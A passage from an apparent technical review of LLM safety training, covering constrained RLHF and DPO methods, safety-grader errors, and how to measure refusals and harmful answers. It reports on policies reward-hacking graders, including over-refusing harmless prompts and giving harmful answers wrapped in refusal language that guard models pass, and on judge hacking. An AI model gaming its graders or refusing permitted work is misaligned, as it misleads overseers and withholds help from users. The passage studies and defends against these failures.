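In the simplest form of dominance, the share of the policy's answers above any given cost must be no larger than the share in a reference distribution. For example, if 5% of the reference answers have a cost above 10, at most 5% of the policy's answers may. The ten-answer policy would fail because one of its answers, or 10%, has a cost above 10, and low costs on the other nine would not change that.

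RAD's stricter constraint suits a developer who can tolerate a few mild violations but wants very few severe ones. However, it also requires the cost model to measure severity accurately at costs far above zero, where the model may have had few training examples. Matching a poor reference would also guarantee little. The 2026 paper's comparison of methods leaves out RAD, so it offers no evidence on how much the stricter constraint helps.

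### A penalty that doesn't adapt

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* takes issue with the multiplier itself. A multiplier reacts after the costs have changed, so it can overshoot, and the theoretical guarantee covers the average over many training iterations. Nobody can release an average of hundreds of policies, and the last one may violate the limit. The proposed alternative is

maximise E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − τ, 0)

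where τ is the limit and λ stays constant. If a batch's mean cost is above the limit, the full penalty applies. If not, the policy trains on helpfulness alone.

The formula resembles RePO's, but it averages before applying the cut-off. With the same costs and a limit of zero, the ten-answer example would receive no penalty. The paper acknowledges that its method enforces safety only on average, and argues that a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

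Its theorem states that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof assumes that a policy within the limit never has a negative reward, which those bounds don't guarantee. If R_max is 10 and ε is 0.5, the theorem requires a λ of at least 20. At 20, the penalty for a violation of 0.5 is 10 points, but breaking the limit could raise the reward by up to 20. Setting λ to 2R_max/ε, or 40 in this example, is safe without that assumption.

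The training settings are also hard to interpret. The paper lists a λ of 20 and thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but its cost model outputs a probability between 0 and 1. If the thresholds really are negative, the mean cost would always be above the limit, and the method would amount to a fixed weight of 20. If the minus sign is only notation, a limit of 0.5 would accept a batch in which four of ten answers are clearly harmful. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released code.

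The most useful experiment in the paper separates the new cost model from the new penalty. The researchers trained four policies and tested them on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, judged by people | Safe and helpful, judged by people | Safe, judged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
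| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Lagrange multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The penalty alone raised safety by 10.5 points, the cost model alone by 14, and the two together by 34.5. WildGuard, which was not used in training, gave similar results. Human preferences were more evenly split. On 1,172 of the project's own test prompts, the new policy won 59.5% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win.

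A fixed penalty still needs tuning. At a λ of 30, the paper's own cost model scored every answer as safe, but the helpfulness scores of many answers dropped sharply.

The paper also reports results on XSTest, but they may not supply the missing over-refusal test. People counted 221 "correct non-refusals" on the 250 safe prompts for Safe RLHF's answers and 225 for the new policy's. The same column includes counts from cost models, which score harm and can't detect refusals, so the human counts may also measure whether the answers were safe rather than whether the policy helped.

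### Constrained training without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a separate cost takes a lot of compute. RePO, for instance, uses the policy, a reference copy, the reward and cost models, and two further models that predict future reward and cost. Constrained DPO avoids much of this computation by putting the multiplier into the preference data.

The method starts with a set of answer pairs and scores every answer with a reward model (R) and a cost model (C). It combines the two scores as R − λC, using the current λ, then randomly relabels which answer in each pair is preferred, with a probability that depends on the difference between their combined scores. DPO trains the policy on the relabelled pairs. The method then samples answers from that policy, measures their mean cost, adjusts λ and repeats.

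Take the harmful answer and the safe, helpful answer from the first table:

| λ | Harmful answer's score | Safe answer's score | Chance that the safe answer becomes the preferred one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 98% |

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way and scored five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts:

| Policy | Mean reward | Mean cost |
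|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Ordinary DPO was the most helpful and the most harmful. Of the policies whose mean cost met the limit of zero, the one with a λ of 0.4 had the highest reward, so it was the best by the method's own standard. Its mean cost was −0.58, but the costs of individual answers varied widely. If they were spread fairly evenly around the mean, nearly half of its answers had costs above zero. The policy with a λ of 1 is therefore probably better to release.

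Constrained DPO with either λ had a higher reward than Safe RLHF, but the Safe RLHF policy started from the weaker Alpaca-7B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The savings depend on how many values of λ the developer tries, since each one needs another DPO run. Because the pairs are fixed, the method can't correct kinds of harmful answers that only the trained policy writes.

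SafeDPO (2025) also turns the constrained problem into supervised training on preferences. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than SafeDPO did, so SafeDPO's main advantage is simpler training.

### Applying the trade-off when the model answers

The same 2026 paper proposes LARA, which doesn't change the policy's weights. A developer samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts, scores them once for reward (R) and cost (C), and uses the scores to find λ. The served model then generates several answers to each request and returns the one with the highest R − λC.

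Finding λ needs no further sampling. Under the exact solution described at the start, training on R − λC would multiply each answer's starting probability by exp((R − λC)/β), so reweighting the existing answers by this factor predicts the mean cost for any λ. The mean cost never rises as λ grows, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give each of the three answers in the first table, and β is 1:

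| λ | Harmful answer | Safe, helpful answer | Refusal | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 4.3 |
| 0.55 | 20% | 73% | 7% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0% | 12% | 88% | −3.6 |

For a limit of zero, the search would settle at a λ of about 0.55. The reweighted policy still gives the harmful answer a fifth of the time, because the constraint limits only the average cost. Picking the best of several samples reduces this problem here, because the safe, helpful answer has the highest combined score at that λ and is chosen whenever it is among the samples.

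For Llama 3.2 3B, the calibrated λ was 0.6. On BeaverTails test prompts, smaller values exceeded the cost limit and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. With the unified Beaver models as judges, LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while Safe RLHF had the best overall balance. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing λ made little difference. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That is plausible, but the evidence that calibration helps then comes only from judges of the same kind as the models that selected the answers.

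*Certifiable Safe RLHF* includes a similar selection step that penalises only the part of an answer's cost above the limit, so a refusal gets no extra credit for being safer than the limit requires. When the step chose from ten samples for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 73 of the selected answers both safe and helpful, compared with 44 when the samples came from Safe RLHF's policy.

Both methods generate and score several answers to every request, so each reply takes more compute. They also offer no protection if someone runs the model without the selection step, which anyone can do when the weights are openly released.

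### Choosing between them

A fixed weight is a reasonable first experiment, particularly when training runs are short enough to try several weights. An adaptive multiplier makes more sense when each run is expensive or the cost model's scale is unfamiliar. A developer can also combine the two by running the adaptive method briefly and using the value where λ settles as a fixed weight.

RePO has the strongest case among the methods that change the constraint, provided the cost model's zero point remains accurate on the policy's own answers. It addresses the harmful answers directly, and its improvement held on two models and with a separate judge. RAD is worth considering when a few severe failures matter much more than many mild ones. The results for *Certifiable Safe RLHF* support training a better cost model at least as much as they support fixing the penalty.

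HC-RLHF's most useful idea is to hold back some prompts and refuse to release any policy that fails a test on them. A developer can do this without using HC-RLHF's training method. The test would be more informative if it bounded the share of harmful answers instead of the mean cost. For example, if human reviewers find no harmful answers in a random sample of 300, the true rate on similar prompts is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

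Constrained DPO suits a developer with a good set of answer pairs but little computing power. LARA suits one who can't retrain the model or who needs different limits for different customers.

None of these constraints limits refusals. Only the helpfulness score discourages them, and it may do so weakly if its training data rewarded polite refusals. Han's experiment with the small vision-language model set separate limits on refusals and harm. Adding a refusal limit, with its own multiplier, is probably the most direct way to stop any of these methods from meeting the safety target by refusing too often.

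## Detecting when the model exploits the grader

A policy can earn a high safety score without becoming a better assistant, either by refusing nearly everything or by giving harmful answers that the grader wrongly scores as safe. Both are reward hacking, but they need different checks and fixes.

When a policy refuses everything, the grader usually grades each answer correctly, because a refusal is harmless. The problem is that the reward omits helpfulness, which we can detect by counting refusals of harmless prompts. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a defence policy trained only on adversarial prompts, which learned to add refusals to harmless ones too. In the paper's example, Llama 3.1 70B then refused a school arithmetic problem about children chasing an ice cream truck. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*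 (2026) lists over-refusal among the main forms of reward hacking in safety training with images, along with invented visual evidence and answers that collapse into a template.

A grader's false alarms also push the policy toward refusal. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the Safe RLHF cost model heavily penalises some safe answers for the terms they contain, whatever the context. A policy can avoid that penalty by refusing to discuss the subject.

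Wrongly passed answers are harder to find, because the training score counts them as successes. Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the same grader scores the answers. Lambert distinguishes this problem, over-optimisation, from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new data by the same measure. An over-optimised model does improve on the measure, but a higher score no longer means it is better at meeting the goal.

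### Why training finds rare errors

The table uses invented numbers for one harmful prompt. The policy's answers start out 60% safe and 40% harmful, and the classifier misses one answer in a hundred. The results come from the exact solution in the first section, with β at 0.5 and a penalty large enough to remove every harmful answer the classifier catches. In the last column, a helpfulness reward model also scores the missed answers 2 points above the safe ones.

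| | Before training | Verdict alone | Verdict and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 98.4% | 52% |
| Harmful, caught | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, missed | 1% | 1.6% | 48% |

The classifier judges 99% of the answers correctly before training and only 52% in the last column, although its weights haven't changed. When the reward uses the verdict alone, a harmful answer that the classifier misses earns the same reward as a refusal, so training does little to make such answers more common. Adding the helpfulness score makes them common by rewarding them more than refusals.

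Some errors are harmless, such as a grader adding the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). An error does damage when it favours answers that training rewards. In a worked example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the reward tracks quality well on the starting model's usual answers but gives its highest score to the worst of three possible answers. The model writes that answer only 2% of the time, so a test on ordinary answers would barely detect the error.

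Choosing the best of many sampled answers can exploit the grader without any training. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies learned safety filters that pass some unsafe answers, which the selection step can then pick more often.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, since anyone can check whether an answer is correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on school mathematics problems. Another language model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with three judges from the same family:

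| Judge size | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Accuracy on new problems, start | Accuracy on new problems, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, so the judge was limiting that policy's improvement. Judges that were better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers before training were exploited less severely, with a rank correlation of −0.69. In every pairing, the judge's errors grew substantially within about 50 steps.

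Wang used no KL penalty, and a safety classifier's errors may be harder for the trained model to exploit than a general model's errors about arithmetic. Still, the experiment suggests that it is risky to rely on a grader's accuracy as measured before training.

### What guard models learn from refusals

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) audits the training data of several guard models. WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, another guard dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

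Some guard models are more likely to pass a harmful answer if it also contains refusal language. Developers often get safe examples from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful examples from models without that training, so a classifier can learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety. WildGuardMix has no examples of harmful answers that contain refusal language, though its individual labels may all be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless.

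Feng and colleagues tested nine guards. WildGuard was among the most affected, but Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also had the weakness. Smaller versions were usually worse than larger ones, which is a reason not to rely on Qwen3Guard 0.6B alone, despite its speed.

Two guards trained on data from Aegis 2.0 were much less affected. That dataset had 5,200 varied safe answers added, including ones that explain the harm, offer other help or steer the conversation elsewhere. The guards differ in other ways too, so the data may not fully explain this. Suppressing a small set of internal components cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

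Feng and colleagues tested classifiers on fixed answers and didn't train a policy against them. They therefore didn't show that a policy would learn to exploit the weakness, though this is a reasonable inference.

### Passed harm during training

Researchers often study over-optimisation by training against one reward model and checking the results with a larger "gold" model that stands in for people, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. Lee and colleagues did something similar for safety in the Jev study. Two reference graders, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from the training runs but did not affect the reward.

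The researchers tracked harmful answers that the training grader passed with high confidence, both as a share of harmful answers and as a share of all answers to harmful prompts. The two shares can move in opposite directions. In one run with Jev's probabilities as the reward, the share of harmful answers that Jev passed rose from 14% to 18%, but harmful answers became much rarer, so the passed ones fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers. The rise in the first share could be mistaken for exploitation, but it happened because the policy had mostly stopped giving the harmful answers that Jev caught and had cut back more slowly on the ones it missed.

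A rise in the share of all answers is better evidence of exploitation. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299:

| Reward | Run | Passed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | 1 | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| | 2 | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev, yes or no | 1 | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| | 2 | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
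| WildGuard, probability | 1 | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| | 2 | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

*Share of all answers to harmful prompts.*

Passed harm, as labeled by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probabilities, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. It rose significantly in both runs that used yes-or-no verdicts. Attack success on HarmBench fell in those two runs as well, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed the increase in passed harm.

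The WildGuard runs come closest to testing the inference from the audit. Passed harm barely changed when Qwen3Guard graded the answers, but it doubled in one run when gpt-oss-120b graded them. Most of the answers behind the rise mixed refusal language with the requested content, and Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. The policies' average harm scores on StrongREJECT also rose. This may be the first sign of a policy exploiting the weakness that Feng and colleagues found, but the increase was significant only in that run and only with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

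Human checks matter because reference graders make mistakes too. In two of the Jev runs, annotators read 60 answers that Jev had passed with high confidence and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 13.3% were harmful according to the final labels. The two annotators often disagreed across the whole audit (kappa 0.21), and they never both called a confidently passed answer harmful. Many of the disputed answers seem to be hard for people to judge too.

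Different graders can also miss the same harmful answers. Jev confidently passed 30 answers from WildGuardTest that human labellers had marked harmful. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of these and WildGuard missed 16, whereas independent errors would produce three or four shared misses. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of ten confidently passed answers that the audit labelled harmful.

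The evidence about cost models is less direct. People found few harmful answers from the final Safe RLHF policy, so it probably didn't exploit the cost model on a large scale. But Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model in every round, so we can't infer much from this result about long training against a fixed one.

### Why two graders disagreed about Qwen's policy

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen's hybrid training raised the share of the policy's direct answers that WildGuard rated safe from 64.7% to 98.1%. The share that the much larger Qwen3-235B rated safe rose from 47.5% to 86.5%. The gap between the two ratings narrowed from 17.2 points to 11.6, so the gap after training doesn't by itself suggest that the policy had learned to fool classifiers.

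With Qwen3-235B as the reference, these averages limit how many unsafe answers WildGuard can have passed. Before training, at least 17.2% of all answers must have passed WildGuard even though Qwen3-235B considered them unsafe. After training, Qwen3-235B considered only 13.5% of all answers unsafe, so the share of unsafe answers that passed must have fallen. With reasoning, this share was at least 15.2% before training and between 14.0% and 16.6% afterwards, so it may have stayed about the same.

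There are at least three possible causes of the remaining gap:

| Cause | Disputed answers during training | People's verdict under the intended harm policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits the training grader | A new kind appears or becomes more common | Mostly harmful |
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard share a blind spot | The same kinds remain while other harmful answers disappear | Mostly harmful |
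| Qwen3-235B applies a stricter harm policy | The same kinds appear before and after training | Mostly harmless |

A developer could tell these apart by saving answers to the same prompts from several checkpoints and scoring them all with both graders. People would then read the answers that the two graders scored differently, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. There may be more than one cause, so the useful result is the proportion of these answers that each cause explains.

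The large gap before training suggests a shared blind spot or a stricter harm policy. Another clue is that the two graders differed by only 0.3 points on answers from the policy trained on the verdict alone. Nearly all of those answers were refusals, which leave little to disagree about. The hybrid policy instead gives partial or redirected help, where harm policies differ most.

Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent either. The Qwen team used a version of it to help label Qwen3Guard's training data, so the two models may share errors that don't appear in the gap.

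### How independent Self-RedTeam's gains are

Self-RedTeam used WildGuard for its reward and for some of its tests. Liu and colleagues offer three lines of evidence that the gains don't depend on WildGuard.

The best evidence comes from attacks that adapt to the model. HarmBench's classifier judged the responses to PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts through selection and mutation. GPT-4o judged the responses to X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns.

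| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

*Attack success rate before and after training.*

All nine rates fell, and neither judge had supplied the reward. The X-Teaming results are less precise because the test covered only 50 harmful behaviours, and the 7B model's improvement of four behaviours could easily be chance. All three models are also from the Qwen family.

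Liu and colleagues also point to the change of grader described earlier. Training Qwen2.5 7B with rewards from Qwen3Guard made it at least as safe, by WildGuard's scores, as training it with rewards from WildGuard. This is good evidence that the model wasn't exploiting errors that only WildGuard makes. It is weaker evidence that the model wasn't exploiting errors that both classifiers make, and Feng and colleagues found one such shared weakness.

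The weakest evidence comes from XSTest, StrongREJECT, OR-Bench and DAN (a set of jailbreak prompts that ask the model to act without rules). Liu and colleagues argue that these benchmarks use predefined labels instead of a guard model. But the labels describe the prompts, so a separate method is still needed to determine whether each answer complies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes matching answers against refusal phrases or using a language-model judge.

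The Self-RedTeam paper's appendix describes cutting answers to 512 tokens before sending them to a harmfulness or refusal classifier, so the classifier could miss harm late in a long answer. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe answers on StrongREJECT also fell from 97.1% to 95.8%, although the paper reports that every score improved.

WildGuard's particular errors probably don't explain most of Self-RedTeam's gains. But none of the three checks included human review of the answers that the graders passed, so those answers could still contain harm that all the graders missed.

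### A monitoring procedure

A developer can look for both kinds of failure with the following steps:

1. **Choose two held-out graders before training.** They should come from different families and, if possible, have different kinds of training data. WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are weak checks on one another because they share the refusal weakness. A guard trained on Aegis 2.0 data may be a better choice. Compare the graders' misses on human-labelled answers, since two graders that miss the same answers provide little more protection than one.

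2. **Plot refusals throughout the run.** Keep separate curves for harmful and harmless prompts, and include harmless prompts with both plain and adversarial wording. Qwen plotted safety and refusals during training, but measured both with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that supplied the reward. Such curves can reveal blanket refusal, but not harmful answers that the grader wrongly passes.

3. **Track passed harm as a share of all answers to harmful prompts.** Calculate it with each held-out grader, starting in the first 50 steps. If either curve rises, pause the run and read the answers behind the increase.

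4. **Have people read answers with high rewards.** Include answers on which the graders disagree, along with a random sample of those that all of them passed. Random reading alone can miss rare problems. If 2% of passed answers are harmful, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one, but at 0.2% the chance is only 18%. At least two people should label each answer under the written harm policy.

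5. **Limit drift, but don't rely on the limit.** Self-RedTeam used a β of 0.01 and stopped after 200 of a planned 300 steps. In two of the Jev runs, Lee and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.01 and halved the learning rate. The policies drifted much less, but passed harm still ended at 1.0% and 1.1%, compared with 0.5% and 1.3% in the main runs. A tighter limit may slow exploitation and give the developer more time to notice it. Saving checkpoints makes it possible to return to one from before the problem began.

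6. **Update the grader when people confirm an error.** Add the wrongly passed answers to its training data, along with similar-looking safe answers so that it doesn't just become stricter. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over repeated rounds of retraining, with gains levelling off after about three. Restarting from the base policy each time was the most robust option, though it left the policy less room to optimise. Keep at least one grader and one set of human-labelled answers out of these updates, or they will no longer be an independent check.

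## Measuring refusals, harmful answers and lost helpfulness

Monitoring can stop a bad run, but a developer still has to measure the finished model. The measurements should show other people what safety training improved, what it made worse, and how certain each change is.

### What to report

A developer should report at least these measures, before and after safety training:

| Measure | Test prompts | What it can reveal |
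|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Harmful, plainly worded | Whether asking directly is enough to get harmful help |
| Harmful compliance | Harmful, adversarial | Whether jailbreaks work |
| Over-refusal | Harmless, plainly worded | Whether alarming words trigger refusals |
| Over-refusal | Harmless, adversarial | Whether the model refuses a style of writing |
| Answer quality | Ordinary requests | Vague or low-effort answers, which refusal counts miss |
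| General ability | Mathematics, coding and science questions | Skills lost in training |

Results for ordinary and adversarial prompts need separate rows because a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other, as Llama 3.1 8B did after self-play without reasoning.

Small changes in general ability scores are often noise. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, reports results from running 14 models three times each. The standard deviation between runs averaged about 1.5 points on GPQA, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 0.25 on a mathematics test. The difference between two GPQA runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a change needs to exceed roughly 4 points to be convincing. If Qwen's scores were equally noisy, its 4.7-point fall on GPQA after hybrid training was just large enough to take seriously.

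### How precise a refusal rate is

If a model refuses a share p of n test prompts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

WildJailbreak's evaluation set has 210 harmless prompts. For a measured refusal rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 210), or about 3 points, so the true rate on similar prompts could be from 2% to 8%.

| Test set | Prompts | Margin at 5% | Margin at 20% | Margin at 50% |
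|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 210 | ±2.9 | ±5.4 | ±6.8 |
| XSTest, safe | 250 | ±2.7 | ±5.0 | ±6.2 |
| OR-Bench, hard | 1,319 | ±1.2 | ±2.2 | ±2.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 2,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.8 | ±2.2 |

*Margins in percentage points.*

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. The formula is also unreliable when the refusal rate is near zero. A model that refuses none of 210 harmless prompts could still have a true refusal rate of about 1.4%.

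When two models answer the same prompts, a developer can learn more from a small set by counting only the prompts on which they differ. Suppose model A refuses 10 of the 210 prompts and model B refuses 17. If B refuses the same 10 as A plus 7 more, a split that lopsided would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If A alone refuses 2 prompts and B alone refuses 9, the probability is about 6.5%. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so readers can judge the difference better if the developer also publishes the individual verdicts.

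Sampling three answers to each of 250 prompts averages out randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing only 250 prompts. The margin of error also leaves out variation between training runs, which moved XSTest over-refusal by up to 8 points when López-Ávila and colleagues changed the random seed.

### What XSTest and OR-Bench can show

XSTest is an easy way to detect severe over-refusal, such as the 74% rate after training on political refusals alone. It can't reliably distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% rate, because the difference is only five prompts. Its safe prompts cover ten types of wording, with 25 prompts each, so one extra refusal raises a type's rate by 4 percentage points.

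Some developers report a single accuracy figure for all 450 XSTest prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. This can hide whether a model refuses too much or too little. A model scores 88.9% whether it refuses 50 of the safe prompts (20%) or complies with 50 of the unsafe ones (25%).

OR-Bench's hard subset is large enough to detect smaller changes. But López-Ávila and colleagues note that its developers generated the prompts automatically, so some of the "harmless" labels may be wrong. If 3% of the prompts were actually harmful, a perfect model would appear to over-refuse 3% of the time, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not remove this error.

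Both sets consist of prompts that look dangerous, so a developer needs ordinary traffic to estimate how often ordinary users will get a refusal. Reflection ran Beam on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refused 2.3% of them and pivoted to something else on another 1.1%. Twelve other open-weight models refused between 1.7% and 4.3%. The margin of sampling error is only about 0.1 percentage points, but some of these refusals may be correct, because the dataset probably still contains some harmful prompts.

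On Reflection's own test of sensitive subjects, Beam failed to help with 18.5% of harmless requests. That figure is more relevant than the WildChat results to a nurse asking about overdoses, but less relevant to someone who mostly wants help with emails.

### Why scores from different graders don't compare

Besides making different mistakes, graders often measure different things. Ettinger and colleagues use WildGuard for most of their safety tests, but they don't use the same label throughout:

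| Test | What counts as success on a harmful prompt |
|---|---|
| HarmBench, WildGuardTest | WildGuard labels the answer harmless |
| WildJailbreak, XSTest | WildGuard labels the answer a refusal |
| StrongREJECT | A separate small classifier gives the answer a high safety score |

The choice of label can reverse a result. Qwen's hybrid policy looked almost perfectly safe under WildGuard's harm label, but it rarely refused, so it would score at most about 6% on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts under Olmo 3's rule. Olmo 3's HarmBench scores also aren't directly comparable with results from HarmBench's own classifier.

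The best solution is to rescore stored answers from every model with the same version of the same grader. If the answers aren't available, it helps to check whether two projects got similar scores for the same untrained model. López-Ávila and colleagues did this before comparing their results with ThinkSafe's. The two projects measured average harmful-answer rates of 26.3% and 26.0% for untrained Qwen3-8B, which suggests similar test conditions. The graders might still disagree on the trained models, whose harmful answers may be subtler.

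### Olmo 3's safety scores by training stage

The Olmo 3 paper gives separate scores for each stage of post-training. The 32-billion-parameter "Think" model reasons before it answers, while "Instruct" answers directly.

| | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Think: longer RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
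| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| HarmBench, harmless answers | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| WildGuardTest, harmless answers | 86.3 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 96.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| StrongREJECT, safety score | 75.9 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 90.5 | 95.5 | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| XSTest, accuracy | 93.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 |

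*Percentages, averaged over three runs; higher is better. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and RL is reinforcement learning.*

The Instruct model changed most during DPO. It refused 51.5% of the harmful adversarial prompts, down from 83.5%, and stopped refusing almost all of the harmless ones. Its HarmBench score improved at the same stage and its WildGuardTest score hardly changed, so safe answers may have replaced many of the refusals. But its StrongREJECT score fell from 95.5 to 89.3, which suggests that harmful answers replaced others.

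For the Think model, DPO made little difference, but when the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, refusals of harmful adversarial prompts rose by 46 points and compliance with harmless ones fell by 7. HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores also improved, so the model did give fewer harmful answers. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, while AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1. In their summary of the longer run, Ettinger and colleagues discuss mathematics, reasoning, instruction following and chat, but not the change in refusals. That change would have been hard to see from XSTest accuracy, which fell by only 2.1 points.

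These tests are also fairly close to the training data. About 77,000 of the Think model's 2.25 million fine-tuning examples used prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the training sets that accompany two of the tests. The team removed training examples that closely matched test prompts, but many prompts in the same style remained. A test from an unrelated project would be better evidence of how the model handles new attacks.

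### How a safety average can reward refusing everything

The Olmo 3 paper's results for K2-V2 70B Instruct, a comparison model from the open-model project LLM360, show why both WildJailbreak rates matter. The model refused nearly everything written in the style of a jailbreak, so it scored 99.6 on the harmful prompts and 5.7 on the harmless ones.

K2-V2 nonetheless has the highest safety average in the main table for the 32B Think model, at 88.5, ahead of the final Olmo model at 83.6. Four of the six tests in the average contain only harmful prompts or reward any harmless answer, so refusing never loses points on them. WildJailbreak's two rates count together as one test, so the 5.7 counts for only a twelfth of the average.

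A model that refused every prompt would score 100 on those four tests, 50 on WildJailbreak and about 44 on XSTest, where refusing is correct for 200 of the 450 prompts. Its average would be about 82, higher than the 69.0 of Qwen 3 32B, a usable assistant. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a safe model from a useless one.

K2-V2 is still useful. It scores 94.5 on the same mathematics test as Olmo, and its XSTest accuracy is 87.9. That accuracy means it refused at most about 22% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 94% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. A user with a plainly worded question would rarely see a refusal, but someone writing an elaborate role-play prompt might get them constantly.

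### Preference training that weakened refusals

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, June 2026) examined why preference training changes refusals. It compared the chosen and rejected answers in Olmo 3's preference data, using patterns inside a language model that correspond to concepts such as refusal. Some pairs rewarded complying with unsafe requests. After DPO on this data, all four models tested gave more harmful answers.

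They also tried two remedies. One removed 5% of the pairs, selected for their effect on refusal. The other kept every pair but added a term to the training objective that favoured the internal signal for refusal.

| Model | Harmful: before DPO | Harmful: DPO | Harmful: pairs removed | Harmful: added term | Compliance: before DPO | Compliance: DPO | Compliance: pairs removed | Compliance: added term |
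|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
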